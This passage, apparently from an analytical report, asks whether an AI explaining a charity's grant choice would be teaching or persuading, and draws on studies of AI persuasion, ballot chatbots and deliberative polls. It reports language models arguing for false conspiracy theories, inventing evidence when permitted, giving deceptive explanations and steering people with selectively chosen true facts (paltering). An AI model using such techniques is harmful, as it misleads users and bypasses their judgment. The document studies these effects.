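The AI's confidence that the reader saw the accurate explanation started at 50 per cent and has moved to 61. Suppose the reader instead takes the test and gets 80 per cent right. In the experiment, 23 people with the accurate version reached that score and nobody with the 55 per cent overlap version did, so the AI could be nearly certain. But knowing which explanation a reader saw is only a stand-in for knowing whether that person understands it. Baer's ratings were even less useful for judging individual understanding, since within most groups they had almost no relation to people's scores.

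The director may also say yes for reasons unrelated to understanding. She may want to get to her next meeting, or feel that someone in her job should already know this. Gaviria and Corredor found in earlier studies that people overestimate their knowledge more on topics they feel they should know about. However, their 2024 experiment with 255 students found no such direct effect.

Testing her costs little by comparison. Three new cases at two minutes each would take six minutes, or $12 of her time. With at least $11,550 at stake, the test is worth that if it raises her chance of choosing well by about a tenth of a percentage point. She has to take the test before the AI acts, and she should take it without help.

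The cases must also be ones where a wrong rule gives a wrong answer. Of the 23 people in Baer's experiment who predicted well with accurate highlighting, nine described the wrong rule and two said they had found no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words, but others may have found a shortcut that happened to work. The director could also use a shortcut, ignoring the odds and comparing only the numbers of people. She would correctly conclude that the long shot saves more people on average than the sure programme. But she would get the third grant wrong, because its possible deaths outnumber the possible lives saved even though its average is still the highest of the three.

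Asking the director to explain her thinking can help too, as doctors do when they ask a patient to repeat a treatment plan in their own words (teach-back), but the wording of the question matters. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes the summary of an experiment by Fernbach and colleagues, in which people became less sure that they understood a political policy when they had to explain in detail how it would work. Listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it had no such effect. So asking the director "What would probably happen if you funded ten programmes like the long shot?" is a better test of her understanding than "Why do you prefer the sure programme?", which is a poor one. But the people who explained a policy also moved towards more moderate views of it, so a question meant only to check what the director knows could change what she decides.

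## Chatbots that change minds on conspiracies and politics: teaching or persuasion

Asking people to explain a policy changed their views as a side effect. In other experiments, researchers have used AI to change minds on purpose, mostly about conspiracy theories and politics. The results matter for the charity director because an AI that explains her two grants could also push her towards one without her noticing.

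Teaching equips someone to decide either way. Persuasion is communication that moves someone towards a particular belief or choice, by good reasons or bad. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. A single conversation can involve more than one of these. A doctor who explains what smoking does to the lungs is teaching, and usually hopes to persuade as well.

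### Why the conspiracy dialogues work

Psychologists have often assumed that people who believe conspiracy theories barely respond to evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) builds on experiments from 2024 in which the same researchers found otherwise. Each participant described a theory they believed and gave their reasons. A language model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then exchanged messages with the participant, answering those reasons with evidence against the theory, and the participant rated the statement again. Belief fell a lot for such a short conversation, and most of the drop remained two months later.

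To find out why, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,290 Americans and changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
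| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed reliably from the original, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. In that version, the AI mostly told stories and appealed to feelings, for example by asking people to think about the victims of the 9/11 attacks. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with GPT-5.2, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

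The AI changed minds just as well when told only to inform, but this doesn't establish that it was teaching. It still argued against the theory, with about as much evidence as before, and mainly dropped the friendly remarks. The experiment shows that facts caused most of the effect, but not whether people learned to weigh those facts or simply gave in to them.

Supplying facts was also the most effective strategy in politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, the AI argued for a set position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or moral appeals. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply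 telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point.

Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomized the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy replies, such as an authoritative tone, may have contributed. Either way, the most persuasive AI would look to an observer much like a diligent teacher, because it gives the learner a lot of relevant information.

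Overall, 81 per cent of the AIs' claims were accurate, but the methods that made the AIs more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI with every persuasive feature combined would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the AIs made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate.

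The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That is a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### The same method in the other direction

If facts change minds because people weigh them well, an AI should be less persuasive when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. A fact-check found that about nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

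| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI raised belief when arguing for the theories about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. People also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative. The researchers then had an AI correct the false claims, and belief fell below its starting level. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The figure rose to 99 per cent after the AI argued for the theory and fell to 10 per cent after the correction. This is one striking case that the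 researchers picked out, but it is hard to say that the participant learned to judge the evidence.

The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, partly because the AI declined to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations and often argued against it instead. In a fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence, and the results differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points.

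Arguing for the truth did give the AI some advantage. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, and only 7 per cent did when it argued for one. But this advantage seems to be largest when people already know something about the subject. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had AIs argue for right or wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Before participants had any experience of the AI, it persuaded them on questions they had felt confident about 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. On questions they felt unsure about, it did no better with right answers than with wrong ones.

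In the first of these experiments, participants became much more confident but no more accurate on the questions they were least sure about. Their average confidence rose from 21 per cent before the conversation to 76 per cent after it, while their accuracy went from 51 per cent to 47 per cent. Accuracy shouldn't be expected to rise much, because the AI argued for the wrong answer half the time.

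Encountering an AI's mistakes helped people resist it only if someone pointed the mistakes out. In another of the experiments, the AI tried to talk people out of a right answer they felt sure of. Without feedback on the four earlier questions, it succeeded 48 per cent of the time if it had been wrong on all four and 38 per cent if it had been right on all four, a difference that could easily be chance. When participants learned the right answer after each question, it succeeded 21 per cent of the time if it had been wrong and 67 per cent if it had been right. The director can expect little such feedback on her grants.

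Explanations make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate whether news headlines were true on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI that labelled a false headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and an explanation written by the older model GPT-3 added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because an honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thinks.

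People found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasoning didn't support the conclusion, so they were checking the logic to some extent. But this doesn't help when a valid argument starts from a false claim.

### True beliefs without better judgment

An AI can also give people true beliefs without improving their ability to form them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the same items with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged new items alone.

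Participants' accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points. On new items, it was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. The study had no group that practised without AI, so participants may have grown bored or careless. Each person also judged only a few new items per session. Accuracy measured at the start of each session, before any contact with the AI, fell by a smaller amount over the study, and that drop could be chance. So the study gives better evidence that people failed to improve than that the AI made them worse.

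This AI's job was to persuade, and one that taught better might have helped participants more. Participants whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate on fakes before that session's help began, and those whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate. These are only correlations, but they fit the evidence from maths classes that learners need to do some of the work themselves.

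How long a belief lasts doesn't show whether someone has learned to judge, because a person can remember a conclusion for years and still be unable to apply the reasoning to a new case. The conspiracy believers were still more sceptical after two months, while between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' first political experiment remained after one month.

### Intent

Definitions of manipulation usually mention a goal or an intention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) cites a definition that also includes exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. By contrast, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as having open goals and succeeding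 only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny.

An AI's intent is a poor guide to its effect on the listener. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by about the same amount whether the researchers told the AI to persuade or to inform, and whether or not they told participants its goal. Intent still matters for assigning blame and for predicting what an AI will do when the facts go against its aim, but the director can't see it. When an AI had often been wrong, Jones and colleagues' participants could usually tell that it was unreliable, but not whether it was mistaken or under instructions to mislead them.

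An AI can also influence people when nobody has asked it to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations on everyday subjects such as marketing and mental health. All but three of the 7,657 AI replies they examined contained a persuasive technique, compared with 63 per cent of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which a good maths lesson also uses, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Framing, or presenting a matter from a particular angle, is more relevant here. It appeared in 34 per cent of the AI replies and about 5 per cent of the human ones.

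Some philosophers count influence as manipulation if it bypasses reason, whatever the motive behind it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of prompting an AI to make someone feel guilty so that they donate to charity. But it also notes that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason, while taking someone's word for something involves little conscious reasoning and is usually harmless. The conspiracy experiments raise a further problem for this view, because when the AI argued for a false theory, it engaged people's reasoning but gave them bad evidence.

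### Truth

A ban on false statements would prevent a lot of harm, judging by how much the instruction to be accurate reduced the AI's success in promoting conspiracy theories. But belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points under that instruction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment where the AI's claims were most accurate. When the AI argued for a theory in these conversations, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three GPT-4o experiments. The AI could select suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them side by side to imply something false, which psychologists call paltering.

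A false statement doesn't always make a lesson manipulative either. A geography teacher who gives the wrong population for Peru is still teaching, though poorly. If the director's AI honestly overestimates the chance that the riskier programme works, it has misinformed her, and better evidence would fix the problem. Better evidence won't help her if the AI already knows the true figure and hides it.

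### Balance

On questions of fact, a balanced teacher gives each side attention in proportion to its evidence. For most of the conspiracy theories, giving both sides equal time would therefore be a mistake. An AI that spent half a conversation on the case for a faked moon landing would leave people with a badly distorted view of the evidence.

That rule doesn't work for the director's choice, because evidence alone can't settle it. A balanced lesson would give her the best case for each way of weighing the odds, much as organisers of deliberative polls try to do in their briefing materials.

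In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a similar standard to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that AI was distorting people's values. They rated a conversation as carrying no such risk if the AI helped the user clarify their own values and offered several perspectives without imposing a judgment, and as carrying a severe risk if the user systematically left moral judgment to the AI. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were rated severe. But in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, they saw at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions.

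The researchers found no conversation in which the AI had demonstrably distorted someone's values. But they looked for signs such as expressions of regret, and a person whose values an AI had quietly changed wouldn't regret the change. Users couldn't be relied on to object, either. Among the conversations they rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

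### Whether the learner could have reached the other answer

If an AI teaches the director well, the same lesson should be able to lead people with different values to different grants. If everybody wanted the long shot after it, the AI would probably have persuaded them as well as taught them.

This criterion needs careful wording, because the people in the conspiracy experiments could also have reached the other answer. All it took was a different AI. The learner's choice should depend on their values and on the facts, and not on which way the teacher leans. As an equation,

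P(c | v, f, t) = P(c | v, f),

where c is the choice, v is what the learner values, f is the facts of the case and t is the teacher's leaning. The equation states that once we know what someone values and what the facts are, learning which way the teacher leaned should not help us predict their choice. It assumes that people have values that stay fixed during the lesson, which may not hold for choices such as whether to become a parent.

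By this standard, the AIs that argued about conspiracy theories failed. Participants were deciding what to believe about the world, so the facts should have mattered most, but the side the AI argued strongly predicted their final beliefs.

### Steering with true facts

Selecting facts persuades listeners because they treat the facts they hear as a fair sample. Suppose eight equally good studies test whether the 1 per cent estimate for the director's riskier programme is sound. Each study has a two in three chance of supporting the estimate if the estimate is sound, and a one in three chance if it isn't. Four studies support it and four oppose it. The director starts at even odds, and each supporting study doubles her odds while each opposing one halves them. If she sees all eight, she stays at 50 per cent.

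If the AI shows her only three of the supporting studies, her odds double three times, to 8 to 1, and she becomes 89 per cent sure that the estimate is sound. With three opposing studies she would fall to 11 per cent. The AI's choice of studies can therefore make a difference of 78 points, and a fact-checker who examined its claims one by one would find no error.

Knowing how the AI chose the studies would protect her. If she knew that it had searched all eight for three that supported the estimate, she should be only about 65 per cent sure the estimate was right, because even if it was wrong, the AI could find three such studies more than half the time. So the AI should tell her how many studies there are and how it picked the ones it showed her.

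Leaving things out is only one way to mislead with accurate facts. *JANUS* (2026), on how language models do this, cites research showing that the order of arguments, the precision of numbers and the way the same thing is described also affect people's judgments. If the AI told the director that the long shot had a "1.04 per cent" chance of success, the decimals would suggest more certainty than anyone has. It could also put the sure programme's 1 per cent risk of failure in the first sentence and the long shot's 99 per cent risk in the tenth.

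These methods could affect how she weighs the grants as well as what she believes about them. The calculation above applies only to a question of fact, where the benchmark is what she would believe after seeing all the evidence. Her weighing has no similar benchmark, so she would find it harder to notice and correct any steering of it.

### Two teachers with opposite leanings

Suppose the director favours the sure programme before her lesson and the long shot after it. She may have discovered that she cares about average lives saved, or the AI may have talked her into the long shot, and her change of mind looks the same either way. If she keeps her first view, that doesn't show she learned nothing, since she may have learned a great deal that confirmed it.

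A developer could find out more by building two AI teachers, one that favours long shots and one that favours safe bets, and telling both to teach without taking sides. The developer would randomly assign people like the director to one of the teachers, and each person would then choose a grant. If 60 per cent of one teacher's pupils chose the long shot and 40 per cent of the other's did, the gap of 20 percentage points would measure how much the teachers had steered them. Differences among pupils of the same teacher would not be a concern, because people have different values.

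The conspiracy experiments give a rough version of this measure. Relative to where they began, the two groups ended up about 25 points apart with standard GPT-4o and about 16 points apart when the AI was instructed to be accurate. These AIs were told to take a side, so teachers who tried to be neutral should produce a smaller gap.

The test would need around 390 people for each teacher to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points when choices are split about evenly. It would also miss any bias the two teachers share. If neither mentioned that the director could split her money between the grants, their pupils might agree with each other and all overlook a better option.

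The director can't run an experiment on herself, but before she decides, she could hear from a second AI that leans the other way. It would only need to cover what the first AI left out or played down, so this should take much less than another 84 minutes. If she changes her mind and can name the fact or argument that changed it, the first lesson was probably incomplete. If she just agrees with whichever AI she heard last, as the participant who worried about chemicals from aircraft seems to have done, she isn't ready to decide.

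### New cases that go against the teacher

A test on new cases can show whether the director learned anything, provided it includes cases where following the AI's leaning gives the wrong answer. If the AI leans towards long shots, the test could include a grant with a 1 per cent chance of saving 800 people. That saves 8 on average, fewer than the 9.9 from the sure programme. A director who has picked up only the AI's leaning will probably say the grant saves more. If the AI leans towards safe bets, the test could include a grant with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,200 people, which usually fails but saves 120 on average.

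The test should measure whether her answers are right, not whether her new outlook carries over to other cases. In the first of the conspiracy experiments where an AI argued both for and against theories, people who heard it argue for one theory also came to believe more in others it hadn't mentioned, and people who heard it argue against one came to believe less in the others. A change that carries over to new subjects is therefore not in itself a sign of learning.

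Writing for an audience might also help. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, private belief rose sharply, but the share willing to post in its favour rose by no more than about 9 points, and none of those rises was statistically clear. People may be more careful about a claim they have to defend in public. The AI could ask the director to draft the explanation she would give her trustees, and she might find that she can't justify a choice that had felt obvious.

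Even a director who passes all of these checks could have adopted the AI's attitude to risk while learning its calculations. She would correctly predict each grant's likely results but weigh them differently than she would have with another teacher. A developer could look for this by having two AIs teach separate groups and comparing the choices of only the people who pass the test on new cases, as long as both groups pass at similar rates. If their choices still differ depending on which AI taught them, differences in what they know about the grants are unlikely to be the reason.

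## California voters and a ballot chatbot

A ballot chatbot is closer to what the charity director needs than the AIs in those experiments, most of which argued for a side. It gives voters facts about a question that depends partly on their values and leaves the choice to them. Californians vote directly on proposed laws, called propositions. In November 2026 they had 14 to consider, and some voters turned to chatbots for help, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026).

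In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested such a chatbot with California voters before the November 2024 election. These voters had a real ballot to fill in, unlike the shoppers in the sweater study, who were only imagining a purchase. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,463 participants one of three propositions. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let cities and counties expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Two people who agree about the likely effects of rent control can still vote differently if one cares more about tenants and the other about the supply of new housing.

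Half the participants could read the official voter guide's pages on their proposition. The other half could question BallotBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that drew its answers only from the guide. The researchers surveyed both groups in October, about a week later, and after the election.

### Answering with the source open

In the first survey, participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open on the same screen, and earned 20 cents for each right answer. The answers to two basic questions were on the first page or two of the guide. The other three questions were in-depth and required looking further, for example to find what fraction of Californians already live under local rent control.

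| | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Time per basic question | 52.6 seconds | 58.1 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 seconds | 60.8 seconds |
| Highly confident but wrong, in-depth | 24.8% | 11.2% |

BallotBot's main benefit was accuracy, which rose by 18 per cent on in-depth questions. It also cut the time people took on those questions by 10 per cent. It didn't help with basic questions, which took people slightly longer, and it saved only about ten seconds over all five questions. The time saving on in-depth questions is uncertain because it was no longer statistically clear when the researchers used the logarithm of the time, which gives less weight to a few very slow answers.

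Some of that accuracy came from copying. About 35 per cent of the 6,805 recorded exchanges with BallotBot began with a pasted quiz question. Someone who pastes in a question and picks the option that matches the reply may learn very little about rent control.

Confident mistakes on in-depth questions roughly halved, but this may be because BallotBot gave people more right answers, without making them better at noticing the wrong ones. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, and confident mistakes fell by about as many percentage points as mistakes in general. The measure is also puzzling, because the guide group's published rate of confident mistakes is slightly higher than its 24.3 per cent rate of mistakes of any kind.

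Before the quiz, participants had also written up to three questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. These questions are closer to what the director needs, because people chose them to help with their own decision. When participants later looked for the answers, those with BallotBot spent about 44 seconds and those with the guide about 25. Roughly 73 per cent of each group said they had found an answer. Ash and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of greater interest, but chatting may also have been a slower way to search.

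How much a user learns from a chatbot also depends on whether they keep asking questions. In a sample conversation that the researchers published, a user asked about the minimum wage, and the first two replies said that opponents feared job losses. BallotBot gave the official estimate only after the user asked specifically about jobs. The estimate was that the number of jobs would change by less than a quarter of 1 per cent in either direction.

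### A week later without the tools

About 80 per cent of participants returned for the second survey, in which they answered three questions without either source. The guide group got 66.2 per cent right and the BallotBot group 65.9 per cent. The margin of error is consistent with a lasting advantage of at most about three points, compared with nearly 14 points on in-depth questions when participants could use the sources. The difference in overconfidence had also disappeared.

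Participants also explained in writing how they intended to vote. A language model scored their reasoning out of ten, and the guide group averaged 4.96 and the BallotBot group 4.79, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had been free to keep using their source during the week, but only about one in seven did. Those who went back to BallotBot scored nine points higher on the quiz than other BallotBot users, while those who went back to the guide gave better reasons than other guide users. People chose whether to go back, so those who did may have been more interested voters who would have done better anyway.

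The equal scores don't show how much either group learned, if anything, because participants took no quiz before they saw their source and the trial had no group without a source. In Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, which reports experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, ChatGPT users learned more than people with no outside help and about as much as people who used Google.

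Whether forgetting matters depends on how people decide. A Californian can fill in a postal ballot with the chatbot open and doesn't need to remember the rent control figures afterwards. Suppose voting well on a proposition requires knowing three in-depth facts, and mistakes are independent. At the trial's accuracy rates, a voter would get all three right 71 per cent of the time with BallotBot open, 43 per cent with the guide open, and about 27 per cent a week later with neither.

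An AI teaching the director should therefore let her decide soon after the lesson, with the figures still in front of her. If the board meeting is postponed by a week, the AI should test her again before it acts. Even with the figures, she needs some unaided understanding to know which questions to ask and to notice when an answer makes no sense. The quiz measured little of this understanding, because most of its questions were about facts in the guide and few required people to apply them to a new case.

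Some of the quiz questions weren't neutral. One was about how the minimum wage affects small businesses and local communities, and the answer marked correct, that it boosts spending and creates jobs, was the supporters' argument. A voter could understand the argument, reject it and lose a mark, like the chess players who saw AlphaZero's move but preferred another. Asking what supporters claim would have been fairer.

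### Newer chatbots and web search

BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model even in 2024, and couldn't find an answer in about 11 per cent of exchanges. A current model would probably help people more while they were using it. There is less reason to expect them to remember more afterwards, since a model that answers every question immediately leaves them even less to work out.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to research a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on a later model, GPT-5 mini. Before and after, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they reasoned. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also describe experiments by Melumad and Yun, with more than 10,000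 participants in total, in which people developed shallower knowledge from language models than from web searches.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 1,147 people in the UK. After researching topics such as immigration and climate change, people believed more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or internet search. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and searchers about 20. This trial also used models from 2024, so the study by Yu and Karatoprak Ersen is the better guide to recent chatbots, though it is small.

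Most voters who consult an AI use a general chatbot that isn't based on an official voter guide. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study from before the 2026 midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions about voting. These chatbots may also give voters advice as well as information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for strategic options to stop a Republican candidate for mayor. It gave her voter guides to read and advised her to vote for the incumbent.

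### What an unchanged vote shows

The last survey, after the election, reached 913 of the original participants. About 85 per cent of the guide group and 84 per cent of the BallotBot group said they had voted on their proposition. The share voting yes was higher in the BallotBot group by 1 percentage point on the minimum wage, 8.6 on rent control and 9.0 on criminal penalties. None of these differences is statistically clear, but with only 218 to 262 voters per proposition, the trial could have missed large effects. On rent control, the plausible effect on the yes share ranges from a 5-point decrease to a 22-point increase.

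Even a precise finding of no change would be hard to interpret. Both groups had the same information, so comparing them would not show whether that information changed their votes. People may also switch in opposite directions. Suppose 100 voters are evenly split on rent control. After a lesson, ten supporters realise that the measure could reduce home building, which they care about, and ten opponents realise that it would protect tenants, whom they care about. Twenty people now vote more in line with their values, but the result is still 50 to 50.

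So an unchanged total doesn't count against the teaching. It is weak evidence of neutrality, because it makes a strong push towards one side less likely. A changed total wouldn't prove the teacher was biased. In the UK trial, researching the topics moved people towards progressive views on average, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The facts may have favoured those views, or both tools may have leaned the same way.

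*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that short conversations with persuasive chatbots shifted voters' opinions, including on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. In experiments during the 2024 UK election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that tools that recommend a party also shifted people's preferences towards that party and affected how they voted.

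A chatbot that only informs seems to influence votes less. Macdonald (2026) describes experiments by the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who didn't identify with a party. Their chatbot answered questions about party positions from sources such as platforms and speeches. Participants' knowledge of where parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about most and by about 4 on other issues, but their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. Sevi suggests that polarised politics may have put these voters off aligning with any party, so the chatbot's neutrality is only one possible reason for the small effect.

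### Measuring whether a vote fits the voter

How well people's choices fit their own views after the lesson is a better measure for the director than the overall vote. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a trial with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. Some used a chatbot that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopaedia of American politics, while a comparison group used whatever source they preferred.

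According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the chatbot users' policy preferences matched their chosen candidates more closely than the comparison group's did. The users also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. Good teaching would ideally produce these results, but there are other possible explanations. Some people may have adjusted their policy views to match a candidate they already liked. The two groups also saw different information, so the benefit may have come from Ballotpedia's content rather than the conversation. In the BallotBot trial, where both groups had the same content, chatting gave no lasting advantage.

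Atkinson and Saproza give an exact measure of fit. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, score how well a party j suits a voter as

fit = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|.

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. If a voter is at 9 on immigration, the party is at 7, and the voter rates the issue's importance at 5, that issue contributes −10. A gap of 4 on taxes, with an importance of 1, contributes −4. The total is −14, and a perfect match would score zero.

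They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and asked it to recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, Gemini chose a party that fitted their views better than the one they had voted for, and for just over one in ten it chose a worse one. It could therefore improve many people's votes on this measure without teaching them anything. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a calculation using the formula and experts' ratings of the parties did. Atkinson and Saproza warn that biases like this are extremely difficult to trace.

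The director couldn't use this shortcut even if the AI were unbiased, because the formula needs the weights wᵢ and she doesn't know how much weight to give a 1 per cent chance. A voter who has never thought about whether tenants matter more to her than new building doesn't know her weights either.

### Asking voters about their values

*CivicChats*, a website built by researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, tries to help voters weigh the considerations. Users choose a ballot measure and one of three kinds of conversation. In Q&A mode, the chatbot explains the measure and the main considerations on each side. In argumentative mode, it makes the case against the user's position. In reflective mode, it asks which values drive the user's reaction, what their position depends on, and what would change their mind.

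Argumentative mode can change total support for a measure without favouring either side. If 60 voters support a measure and 40 oppose it, and the chatbot persuades one in ten of each group to switch sides, it loses six supporters and gains four, so support falls to 58. A developer who looked only at the total might suspect a bias against the measure, although the chatbot was equally persuasive with both groups.

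Reflective mode comes closest to the help the director needs once she knows the facts. An AI could ask her what success rate would make the long shot acceptable, or whether she would still choose the sure programme if another charity were already funding it. Her answer to the second question might help her see whether she wants lives saved or wants to be the one who saves them. But an AI can also steer her through the questions it chooses. If it asked only how she would feel if the long shot failed, it would push her towards the sure programme.

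A language model grades CivicChats conversations for qualities such as even-handedness, but the developers acknowledge that a well-behaved chatbot may not help voters. To find out whether it does, they are running a preregistered study comparing the three modes with non-chatbot sources of information. According to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, the outcomes include how well voters understand a measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are, and how well they justify their positions. The researchers also plan to check whether any effects last a month. They appear to have published no results by early December 2026.

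The one-month check may be more informative about values than about facts. Someone can forget the figures and still hold a view they worked out carefully, so the director might forget how to calculate the averages but keep a settled attitude to long shots. If her attitude changed every month with no new information, the lesson hadn't settled the question. A stable view is harder to interpret, because she might have held it before the lesson and never examined it.

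The amount of thinking an AI does for people may also matter. In interviews for *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study of an AI system that helps people read bills, participants valued ready-made perspectives because these saved them time and raised issues they might have missed. But one said that working without them "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more", and another worried that they could restrict thinking. The director could get some of both benefits if the AI asked her to write down what matters to her about the two grants before showing her what other people have considered.

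## Deliberative polls: balanced teaching as a standard

A deliberative poll also begins by asking people what they think before showing them anyone else's arguments. An ordinary opinion poll records what people say about a question they may never have considered. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a random sample of the public would say if it had time to learn about the question and discuss it. The organisers try to teach people without favouring an answer, so researchers can compare their results with those of an AI's teaching.

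### From the first questionnaire to the last

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. A research organisation had drawn them at random from a nationally representative panel, and all but three stayed to the end.

Before seeing any material, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. The briefing was 60 pages long, according to *America in One Room*, an account by Helena, one of the organisations behind the event. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked the briefing for accuracy and balance.

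In Dallas, the organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained to hide their own views. The groups discussed the arguments and agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with each other. Spotlight PA (2025), a Pennsylvania news outlet, watched a group at a later event in Philadelphia discuss whether voters should have to show identification. After about 15 minutes, the group agreed that they should, as long as nothing stopped people from getting an ID. Its members decided to ask the experts whether the cost of an ID could count as a poll tax (a charge for voting). They had identified a fact that their own view depended on, and an AI would want the charity director to do the same.

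On the last day in Dallas, participants filled in the questionnaire again in private instead of voting or raising their hands. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussions.

### Hours, staff and money

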